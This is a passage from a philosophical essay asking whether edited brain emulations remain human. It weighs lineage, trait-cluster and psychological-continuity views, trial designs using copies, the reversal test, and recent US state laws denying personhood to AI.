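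A copy does not inherit traits the way a child does, though. *Being Human is a Kaleidoscopic Affair* (Kronfeldner, 2024) describes biological and cultural inheritance as separate channels, and argues that culture can change while biological inheritance stays the same. A saved state combines the two channels, and it carries many effects of the genes without the genes themselves. The auditor's calm temper, which she may owe partly to her genes, is in the same file as her knowledge of tax law, and an engineer can alter either.

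Whether copying a mind counts as descent depends on why ancestry matters. If ancestry matters because it explains why descendants are the way they are, copying explains this better than sexual reproduction does. But if it matters because interbreeding ties a population together, copying does not create those ties.

Descent is also too broad a test on its own. Humans descend from small mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs, but belong to a different species. Biologists therefore also need a way to decide where one species ends and the next begins, and they disagree about how to do it. A common test is whether two populations still interbreed. By that test, emulations would branch off from humanity at the first scan, so they would be descendants of humans but not human themselves, however little anyone edited them.

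The same test would divide emulations from each other, since copies don't interbreed. Each clan would be a separate line unless something passed between clans, as licensed edits might. A clan that buys another's edit takes in a piece of that clan, roughly as bacteria pick up genes from other bacteria. Shulman expects firms to keep their experimental results secret. If clans did the same, they would take in nothing from each other, and an economy of 1,000 clans could contain 1,000 species.

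Interbreeding may not be the only thing that unites humans as a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that humans also recognise one another and communicate in particular ways. On that basis, an emulated auditor who still phones her sister belongs to humanity along with her, at least while the emulation runs slowly enough for the two to talk.

### Traits held together by shared causes

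The philosopher Richard Boyd thought that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together, and that it is a mistake to look for traits every member must have. Storms are one of his examples. No two are alike, but the conditions that produce high winds also tend to produce heavy rain, so a forecaster who sees some signs can predict others. Human traits cluster too. Someone who loves her husband will probably grieve for him if he dies, and someone who can talk can learn from people she has never met.

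This suggests testing edited minds by checking whether enough of the cluster is left, though the philosophers who come closest to such a test mostly don't offer one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyd's account doesn't give conditions for belonging to a species. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, defines human nature as the traits people tend to have because of how their species evolved, such as walking on two legs or reacting with fear to an unexpected noise. But he denies that these traits decide who is human. Some people with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, don't have fear reactions but are still human.

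Machery also accepts that human nature can change. In his example, dark skin stopped being part of it if skin colour began to vary about 7,000 years ago. This makes his account hard to apply to emulations, because he has to know whom to count before he can say what is typical. Suppose 10 billion biological people live beside 90 billion emulations who never grieve. If the emulations are human, grief is no longer part of human nature, because nine humans in ten don't grieve, but if they aren't, it still is.

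Hull had a more basic objection to clusters. If you sort organisms only by which traits go together, you can divide them into species in indefinitely many ways. Suppose an emulation never sleeps, is never bored and has no interest in romance, but otherwise resembles the auditor. If the test for being human is having eight of ten listed traits, and the list includes sleep, boredom and romantic interest, she has seven and fails. If a sense of humour replaces sleep on the list, she has eight and passes.

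Cluster theories also handle variety badly. In *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005), Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen object that a theory based on similarity between individuals can't account for stable differences within a species, or for its history. If a clan of emulated minds kept a few copies easily bored, those copies would differ permanently from the rest but belong to the clan just as much.

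A list of human traits based on people alive today could also exclude many of our ancestors. People with modern bodies lived for about 100,000 years before signs of modern behaviour became widespread, and many mental traits that are common now were probably missing from most people for two-thirds of our species' existence.

Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, defends what he calls a trait cluster account, but he too rejects sorting traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't. In earlier work he described human nature as a set of widespread causal connections, such as the one between suffering abuse in childhood and becoming aggressive towards one's own children. This is a useful way to think about edits, because they often change a connection but leave the traits it links. After engineers weakened the widow's attachment, she can still lose people and can still be sad, but losing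 the translator no longer makes her sad.

### What keeps an emulation's traits together

Genes, growth and upbringing produce the cluster of human traits in living people. These causes no longer act on an emulation, but an unedited one should still have the mental traits, because the causes shaped the brain before the scan. If the auditor's love and grief depended on the same circuits before the scan, they still do in her emulation, and editing one would probably affect the other.

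The difference between altering a human and editing an emulated mind appears over generations. When Prozac made Kramer's patient Tess more confident, it changed only her, and any children she had would have developed their own temperaments from their own genes and families. A man who lost his amygdala in an accident can still have children who startle at loud noises. Human reproduction keeps restoring the usual traits, but if a clan removes grief from a saved state, every copy started from it lacks grief, because copies don't go through a childhood in which it could develop again.

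Which traits stayed together would then depend instead on what employers pay for. Traits that support social life would probably last, as Hanson expects, but grief might not, since teams may not need it. Even if emulations and people closely resembled each other for a while, different causes would keep each group's traits together. Boyd defined kinds partly by such causes, so his account gives some reason to treat the two populations as different kinds from early on.

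Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, would be less concerned about this. They explain human lives by the whole system of organism and environment that supports human development, and that system can change radically over time. On their view, software and even employers might become part of it.

### Six cases compared

The table applies each view to the kinds of emulation that employers might want. The lineage column counts copying as descent, because on the stricter view every entry would be "no". The trait column ignores bodies.

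The last column covers a different question, whether the emulation is psychologically continuous, in Parfit's sense, with the person who was scanned. Continuity requires a chain of strong connections, and Parfit called connections strong if there are at least half as many as there are from one day to the next in almost everyone's life.

| Emulation | Human by lineage? | Human by traits? | Continuous with the original? |
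|---|---|---|---|
| Spur that runs for an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast mind after three centuries | Yes | Probably | Yes, with few direct links |
| Mind that doesn't sleep | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Mind that craves work | Yes | In doubt | Probably |
| Mind that can't grieve | Yes | In doubt | Yes |
| Member edited for total loyalty | In doubt | Probably not | In doubt |

The fast mind has had no edits, so she should keep the human range of feeling and reasoning. Her traits are still in doubt because 300 years of learning might alter a brain that never had to last so long. Her continuity with the scanned woman is unbroken, but few direct links remain. If she loses 2% of her remaining links each year, she keeps 98% of them from one year to the next but only 0.2% after 300 years.

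A mind without sleep lacks only one of many common human traits. Jouvet's patient went about four months without sleeping, and nobody doubted that he was human. The sleepless mind's psychological continuity is less certain, because its old memories might fade faster, although each day would probably still connect strongly with the next.

Craving is a human trait, and when Parkinson's drugs made some patients gamble, they were ill but still human. Whether the mind that craves work is still human is in doubt because the craving may displace her other traits. She has the whole cluster of human traits if she still wants friends and novels after her shift, but she has lost several at once if she wants only to work on invoices. Either way she would remember her life, so she is probably continuous with the original, although many of her intentions would be new.

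Losing grief alone would not take someone out of the cluster of human traits, since people vary widely in how they grieve. But engineers might remove grief by weakening attachment in general, which would also remove love and friendship. Fukuyama's claim that good and bad traits depend on each other implies that this would often happen. The griefless mind still has her memories and most of her character, so her continuity with the original person is not in doubt.

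The loyal member has the most doubtful entries. She descends from a human being as much as any other copy does, but her clan may accept no outsiders and share no edits, so it is the most likely to count as a separate species. Her traits are doubtful because she can still talk, reason and feel pain, but she can no longer question her aims and uses her remaining abilities to serve the clan. If the clan had instead selected a devoted soldier and left her mind unedited, the entry for traits would be "yes".

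Whether the auditor remains continuous with her earlier self depends on how her psychological links to yesterday are counted. Suppose 40% of them are memories and the rest are wishes, intentions and character traits. If the edit replaces nine-tenths of the rest, 46% of the links remain, just short of the required half. If memories make up 50% of the links, the same edit leaves 55%, which is enough. Parfit gave no method for counting links precisely enough to choose between these figures.

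### A thousand small edits

A clan could create the loyal member by adopting Hanson's 1,000 useful tweaks one at a time. Suppose version 0 is the unedited auditor, version 1,000 wants only the clan's success, and nobody could tell any two neighbouring versions apart after spending a year with them. It seems absurd that a single tweak could turn a human being into something else, but if none does, version 1,000 is human.

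Parfit used a similar series, which he called the Combined Spectrum, to think about personal identity. He imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells to make him more like Greta Garbo. At one end they replace nothing, and at the other they replace everything, so the woman who wakes up has no connection with him. He was sure that he would survive at the first end and not at the second, but he found it hard to believe that somewhere in between, a few extra cells would make the difference between living and dying. He concluded that in the middle cases, "Would it be me?" is an empty question, because once we knew every fact about the cells and the resulting person's mind, there would be no further fact to discover.

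Everyone on Parfit's spectrum is human, so his example can't by itself show that humanity can be lost gradually. But his reasoning also applies to traits. Once we know exactly what version 500 feels, wants and can do, it is hard to see what more we would learn from knowing whether she is "really" human. On the generous lineage view, every version is human because copying links it to the first.

Psychological continuity gives a stranger result, because it depends on how the tweaks are made. If the auditor lives for a day after each tweak, every version is strongly connected to the one before, so the whole series is continuous. If a clan applies all 1,000 tweaks to version 0 at once, the direct connection may be too weak to count. The two procedures could produce almost the same mind, yet only the first would preserve the original person. This makes continuity a weak safeguard, because a clan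 could easily satisfy it by running each intermediate version for a day, which would take less than three subjective years of computing in total.

### A limit, a scale or several meanings

One response is that there is a sharp limit, but we don't know where it is. Some philosophers say this about every vague word, including "heap". Which tweak crosses the limit would depend on the order in which they are made. If the limit is 500 tweaks, the 501st makes the auditor nonhuman, but the same tweak could come first in another order and leave the auditor human. The number of different versions with exactly 500 of the 1,000 tweaks has 300 digits, so nobody could inspect them all.

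Lawmakers could still limit the number of edits, just as they set a voting age without believing that people suddenly mature at 18. But a firm could evade that limit by combining ten edits and reporting them as one, whereas age is hard to manipulate.

Treating humanness as a scale avoids the paradox, because each tweak can make the auditor slightly less typical without making her a different kind of being. A scale also fits the trait view well. But somebody has to choose how much each trait counts, and some decisions, such as whether she may vote, are all or nothing and still need a cutoff. Fukuyama's fear that people would start grading one another also applies directly to a scale.

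Ancestry can also come in degrees. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains. An emulation built from 100 people would get about 1% of its ancestry from each and would not continue any of their lives. It could still have every typical human mental trait, and all its ancestry would be human.

Kronfeldner would say that "human" has several meanings and that people should say which one they are using. She separates the traits that decide membership, the traits that are typical and important, and the resources that explain how those traits develop. Philosophers have often used "human nature" to cover all three, treating reason, for example, as inborn, typical and the mark of a human being. According to *What's Left of Human Nature*, a review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she tries to keep what is useful in the concept, whereas Hull wanted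 to drop it.

She also recognises a social sense of "human", in which a being, such as a humanoid from science fiction, can qualify just by being able to treat others, and be treated, in certain moral ways. She thinks no sense has priority unless we decide to give it priority. The unedited auditor could therefore, without contradiction, be outside *Homo sapiens* but descended from it, have typical human feelings, and be fully human in the social sense. The biological sense matters to a doctor predicting whether a drug will work on the auditor, while a friend deciding whether to trust her needs the social one.

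Using different senses of "human" for different questions seems the best of the three responses, because people do ask different questions about edited minds. But it could be abused. An employer could call his copies human when he claims that humanity has a great future, and nonhuman when they ask for time off. Someone who worries about human extinction also still has to say which sense of "human" they mean.

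### Which humanity people fear losing

On the strict lineage view, humanity survives as long as some biological people do, even if only ten thousand remain on a reserve. Even a trillion emulations would not count. Suppose the last biological people die and the emulations grow babies from stored DNA sequences. The babies would not qualify under Hull's exception, which covers an artificial being who can have children with ordinary humans, because no ordinary humans would be left. If a single fertile person had survived, the babies might qualify, but it is hard to believe that whether they are human depends on that one person.

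The generous version, by contrast, includes too much. If copying counts as descent and no amount of editing breaks the line of descent, an economy of minds without love, humour or curiosity would still count as humanity. So would the economy Bostrom imagines, in which nobody is conscious, if its programs descended from scanned brains.

The trait view can also err by counting too many beings as human. If beings on a distant planet had evolved separately with our affections, jokes and griefs, they would be human on this view. Humanity would then survive the death of everyone on Earth, which few people would find reassuring.

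Part of the fear of extinction is the fear that we and our children will die, which doesn't depend on any theory of species. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler tried to isolate the rest in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) by imagining that everyone becomes infertile, so that humanity ends without anyone dying early. He thought many people would lose confidence in the value of what they were doing, and that work such as cancer research would come to seem pointless.

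If Scheffler is right, people want successors who will take over what they care about. Such successors need a connection with us, so that they can receive our libraries and unfinished work, and enough of our traits to care about them. The beings on the distant planet lack the connection, while a clan of totally loyal copies has it but might care so little about the libraries that it deletes them to save storage.

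If the distant beings reached Earth, found the libraries and fell in love with the music, someone who had worried about extinction would have more reason to be glad of them than of the clan, even though the clan are our descendants. This suggests that traits matter more than ancestry, and that ancestry matters partly because it has always been how the traits were passed on.

Ancestry may also matter for its own sake, as parents love children who share none of their interests. But few parents would choose to have a child who could not love anyone, and the people who approve the first edits will make a similar choice.

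A sequence of small edits could also end humanity, in the sense people care about, without anyone noticing when it happened. Each version of the auditor would find almost no difference between herself and the one before. Only someone who still ran version 0 could introduce her to version 1,000 and ask each what she thought of the other.

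## Who decides whether an edited mind is still human

A clan that had stored the unedited auditor could introduce her to the copy with a thousand edits, but somebody would still have to judge whether the edited copy was human. Everyone who might judge either has a stake in the answer or lacks some of the knowledge needed to give it.

### The auditor before and after

The edited auditor is the best judge of many edits, because she knows better than anyone what her life is like now and she has to live it. If engineers have made her less shy, she can compare her evenings with the ones she remembers and say which she prefers. But her approval is worth little when the edit has also changed her judgement, as the current did in the manic patient with Parkinson's disease, and people argue most about edits of this kind.

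The woman who existed before the edit has unaltered judgement, and her values are the ones at risk, but she must judge a life she has never led. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates the problem with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who accepted say that it is wonderful and that they would never go back, but they say this as vampires, and you can't find out what it is like without becoming one. An auditor who asks edited copies how they feel is likewise hearing from minds that have already been changed.

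Her unedited copies can at least watch her. They share all her memories up to the edit and could work beside her for a year. But if the edit adds 5% to her output, they will lose their jobs to her, which gives them a reason to call the edit a disaster. If the clan divides its profits among its members, they have a reason to call it a success.

They might also prefer their own condition because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current service. About 60% of those with reliable power preferred what they had, and only 6% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable power, 58% preferred what they had and 6% wanted the reliable service. Two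 copies of the auditor could similarly each be sure that hers was the better mind.

### Running both versions

A firm could learn much more by testing an edit on copies of the same emulated mind, which is impossible with human patients. Before the edit, the emulated auditor who is to be edited writes down what she would count as failure, such as no longer wanting to see her sister. The firm saves her, starts 40 copies from that state and edits 20 of them. All 40 live and work for a year. Then the edited and unedited copies question each other, and interviewers question all of them without knowing which were edited. If the edit has failed by her standard, the firm goes back to the saved state.

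The firm needs a group of edited copies and a group of unedited ones because unedited copies also drift apart. Suppose 9 of 20 edited copies have stopped phoning the sister, compared with 2 of 20 unedited ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the edit is probably responsible. If the firm had run one copy of each kind and only the edited one had stopped phoning, it would have had almost no evidence that the edit was the cause.

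At a dollar an hour, 40 years of computing would cost about $350,000. A clan with a million working copies would recover that in seven hours from a 5% gain in productivity. At 1,000 times human speed, the trial would be over within a day, so a large clan could hardly claim that it was too slow or too expensive.

The firm also has to choose what to compare the edited copies with. If it tests each edit only against the previous version, a thousand small changes can add up without any trial detecting a problem. Comparing with the original auditor avoids this, but a copy of her started from an old saved state would find much that was strange for reasons unrelated to the edits, such as new jobs and new laws. The firm could instead keep a few unedited copies running throughout, so they know the same world as the edited ones.

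A trial like this can show what changed and whether the edit caused it, but not whether the change matters. Suppose an unedited copy asks an edited one why she cut off her sister, and the edited copy answers that her sister had criticised her for thirty years and she is glad to be free of it. The unedited copy thinks the edited one has lost something, while the edited copy thinks she has recovered from something. They agree on the facts, so a longer trial with more copies would not resolve their disagreement. The written standard resolves it only by relying on the list the woman made before the edit, and she may have left out something important.

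Going back also affects the 20 edited copies, who by then have lived for a year and may not see themselves as failures. The firm could let them carry on and stop using the edit for new copies, although the 20 would be uncompetitive if the edit had also made them worse at their work.

### Checking for attachment to the present

When two copies know the same facts and still disagree, a panel could use Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to check whether either is merely defending what she is used to. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would also be bad. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few possible levels of a trait are better than those on either side, so it would be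 a coincidence if the present one were. If the person can't explain it, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a panel rejects an edit that would shorten the auditor's mourning by a tenth, but nobody thinks lengthening it by a tenth would be an improvement either. The panel then has to explain why people mourn for about the right length of time. Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of answer. Evolution may already have found the best value, the drawbacks of changing it may outweigh the gains, the risks may be too high, or the change may produce better lives without benefiting anyone who exists now.

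The first three answers are weaker for an emulation than for a living person. Mourning evolved in conditions unlike a virtual office, only one copy would have to adjust to the edit, and the firm could undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier state.

The fourth answer holds up better when an edit is large. Bostrom and Ord accept that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the person she was, but they reply that children also change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison doesn't suit an edit for total loyalty, because growing up usually widens what a person can think and want.

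They also grant that the test is less conclusive for large changes. A panel can reject both total loyalty and no loyalty without bias, since the best level could easily lie in the wide range between them. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognise. The test also covers only consequences, so an employer who edited the auditor without asking her could still pass. But the panel can apply the test to the edited copy too. If she refuses to go back, the panel can ask whether she would like the edit to be slightly stronger. If she refuses that as well, she too has to justify keeping her current level of loyalty.

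Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists make up for it with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so people begin to grow cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, although leaving it out has the same result as enhancing a healthy population. This version is less persuasive for emulations, because undoing an edit is not like poisoning a water supply. If engineers had made an edit to offset a fault that deepened the auditor's grief, and then repaired the fault, she could reasonably ask them to remove the edit as well.

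### What biological people think

Biological humans invented the word "human", and they have the most reason to care what their successors are like if emulations replace them. Most of the research on how they judge changed minds is about whether somebody is still the same person, which differs slightly from whether she is still human.

Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people which of 19 traits they would take a drug to improve. People were much readier to improve their concentration than traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, and only about one in ten wanted a drug to make them kinder. How fundamental they thought a trait was affected their willingness to take the drug more than their view of whether it was morally acceptable. In another study, people lost their reluctance when an advertisement said the drug would enable who they were instead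 of enhancing it. An employer would therefore probably meet little resistance to edits for concentration, and might overcome much of the resistance to other edits by describing them as enabling who people already are.

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which changes people think make someone a different person. In one, participants read about a man who had received a partial brain transplant. Depending on the version, he had lost his memories, his desires, his ability to recognise objects or his conscience. Participants thought he was least like his old self when he had lost his conscience. In another experiment, participants judged imaginary pills that each altered one trait, and again gave most weight to moral traits. The next year, Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in the patients' moral traits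 best predicted whether relatives felt that the patient had become somebody else, and memory loss mattered much less.

By this standard, a sleepless auditor with some gaps in her memory is still herself, but a copy edited for total loyalty is not if she would now cheat a client whenever it helped her clan, even if she remembers every day of her old life. If we simply counted psychological links instead, the loyal copy's memories might be enough to make her continuous with the original.

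But people's answers also depend on whether they approve of the result. In a 2015 experiment, Kevin Tobia described an accident that changed a man's character. People were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. A panel of ordinary people might therefore approve an edit that made the auditor more patient and considerate, even if her employer had forced it on her.

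Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) asked people what they thought of a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. People who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve, while people who cared strongly about purity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn him. In a 2021 paper, the group found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a measure of how manipulative someone is, also approved more. These traits have little to do with whether an emulation thinks or feels, but they could affect a jury's verdict on the auditor.

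### Experts and employers

Experts could run the trial with 40 copies and interpret the results better than a jury could. But they have no special authority on whether a change matters, and they are unsure of the basic facts about consciousness. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. If experts can't tell whether a mind feels anything, they can't certify that it still feels what a human would. The article recommends Britain's approach to animals, in which a standing committee advises Parliament on sentience as the science develops. Under this approach, experts report what they know and elected politicians are responsible for the decision.

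An employer would know more about the auditor's copies than any committee, because he would have the results of every trial. He would also lose some money on a bad edit, and a client who wanted an unedited auditor could pay extra for one. But the price of an audit reflects what clients want from the auditor's work, and few would pay more for an auditor who can still grieve.

An employer could also want the law to recognise an emulation as a person, but only to avoid liability. Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that if the law made AI systems persons, the people who built them might escape liability, much as a company protects its owners. If the auditor is a legal person, a client whose accounts she ruins may have to sue her, and she owns nothing. According to The Regulatory Review, the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the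 AI". This worry is reasonable, but addressing it doesn't require denying that the auditor is a person. Employers are already liable for much of what their human employees do at work, and the same rule could apply to emulations.

### Laws that deny personhood to machines

Courts must hear both sides and give reasons, but legislatures can write the rules that courts apply, and several US states have recently written some on legal personhood. Liebman traces the first to Idaho, where in 2022 a legislator warned her colleagues about trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The resulting law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list. By The Regulatory Review's count, at least nine states have passed or considered such laws. That count includes North Dakota, but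 Liebman points out that legislators there removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person".

| State | Status | What can't be a person | Would this include an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, animals, environmental elements | Probably |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | Eleven categories, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and plants | Probably, but open to argument |
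| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware, any machine | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill pending in June 2026 | Any system that can simulate humanlike thought | Almost certainly |

Utah's wording leaves the auditor's lawyer the most room to argue. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) does not define artificial intelligence, so he could say that her intelligence is natural because it developed in a living brain and engineers only copied it. The last of the law's eleven categories covers any other member of "a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and biologists would not place a computer model in any domain. A judge could still call her an inanimate object. The chapter also defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, and on the strict lineage view she has never been one. Missouri, South Carolina and Washington have considered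 bills with the same categories.

Tennessee's law leaves much less doubt. FastDemocracy summarises it as excluding "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". The sponsors were concerned with other cases. Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots standing for election and robots appointed as chief executives. Companies remain persons, according to LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837*, so a firm that owned the auditor would be a person in Tennessee, but she would not.

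Ohio's bill would go furthest. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which describes an emulation quite well. According to Strohacker's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would declare all such systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or leading a business. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, its sponsor answered that humans bear God's image. News From The States quotes him as saying that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. He is right on the lineage view, under which nothing the auditor said in her own defence would count.

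These laws would distinguish emulations from humans at the scan, so none would require a judge to consider edits. A biological patient who lost his conscience to a brain injury would still be a person in all four states, while an unedited emulation of a kind woman probably wouldn't be a person in any of them. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah also treat embryos as people. Some defend that status by arguing that an embryo has the potential to become a person, but an emulated auditor would already have fifty years of memories and an opinion about her own legal status.

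A law that New York's governor signed in October 2026 prohibits companion chatbots from leading children to believe that the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). The rule makes sense for chatbots that pretend to be a child's friend. But if a court applied it to an emulated woman, her employer could break the law by letting her tell her ten-year-old niece "I missed you".

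### How courts have treated animals

American judges have faced the question mainly in cases about animals. Liebman reports that they have consistently refused to treat animals as persons, partly because earlier law excluded them and partly because lawmakers had humans in mind. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled 5–2 that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could not use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. Fifty years earlier, in a case about fetuses, the same court had held that legal personality is "not a question of biological or 'natural' correspondence".

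The auditor would have a stronger case than the animals on one point. In 2014 a lower New York court rejected a claim on behalf of a chimpanzee named Tommy because chimpanzees can't take on legal duties. An emulation can sign a contract, keep it, and understand why she should. Edits would matter under this test, because a copy edited for total loyalty might break any promise her clan told her to break. If judges relied on species instead, even the unedited auditor would lose.

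She might not get to make the argument. Liebman notes that under current rules only a person has standing to bring a case, so she would already have to be a person to ask a court whether she is one. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Colorado applied this rule to five zoo elephants, holding that they could not claim their freedom, however intelligent they were, because they were not persons. Some foreign courts have been more willing to grant such claims. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil.

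Most legal scholars would allow more flexibility. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which is how companies and ships became persons. Under the "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, so a state could give an emulation the right not to suffer cruelty without giving her a vote. Separating these rights would be useful because an owner could copy an emulation a million times before an election. Courts often say that legislatures should make such choices, but Liebman thinks they defer too readily, given how poorly informed the debates in Idaho and Utah were. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought Happy's case, has challenged Utah's law for taking the decision away from judges. That challenge was still pending in June 2026.

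### Rules about brains

Laws on neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain) deal more directly with changes to a mind. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes brain-reading headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which stresses consent and warns employers against using such devices to monitor productivity.

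These rules protect people with living brains, so they might not protect the emulated auditor. The Chilean approach could even work against her. A saved state is the most complete record of brain activity possible, and a court might decide that it belongs to the woman who was scanned. If that woman had survived the scan and changed her mind, she could demand, as Girardi did, that the firm delete her data, which would include every copy of the auditor.

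All such procedures are also slow. Tennessee's bill took 448 days to go from introduction to law, which is more than 1,200 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. The Regulatory Review proposes that laws denying personhood should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. That interval is sensible for today's software, but an emulation at that speed would wait 10,000 subjective years for the first review.

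### Would anyone recognise emulations as human?

Caplan expects the law to turn out much as these statutes suggest, because most people would not see emulations as human and legal systems would follow them. He argues that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, so people feel little for anything else, apart from mild sympathy for other large mammals. The votes so far fit his prediction. Tennessee's House passed its bill 93 to 2, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar one 94 to 2. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Oklahoma bill's sponsor told reporters before the vote that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

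But those legislators were voting about chatbots, not about an emulation of a dead colleague who remembered serving with them and could ask them about their votes. People's sympathy for her might depend more on whether they had known her than on what she was made of.

In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that because the first scans would be fatal, anyone who did not see emulations as human and expect decent treatment would have to be scanned by force. The first volunteers would therefore have a motive to insist on recognition as human, but it doesn't follow that anyone else would agree with them. They would be a small group, chosen for their unusual opinions about survival, asking everyone else to accept those opinions. If the first emulations were generic models built from many brains, as Schons expects, no volunteer would be in a position to insist.

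Mark Bahner, commenting on Caplan's post, makes the opposite prediction. He thinks the law would almost certainly treat emulations as human, so hardly anyone would build them. A mind with a right to the minimum wage would cost more than a program without feelings that did the same job. If he is right, firms would have a financial incentive to edit emulations until nobody thought of them as human.

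Before the scan, a volunteer could try to protect her copies by making the firm promise to keep an unedited copy running, let that copy question every edited one, and restore the old version if an edited copy did not meet her written standard. Tennessee law, though, would probably count the woman who signed the contract as dead, and the copy would not be a person who could sue to enforce it. The volunteer might do better to leave money to a living trustee whose job would be to take the firm to court, much as some people leave money to a trustee for their pets.
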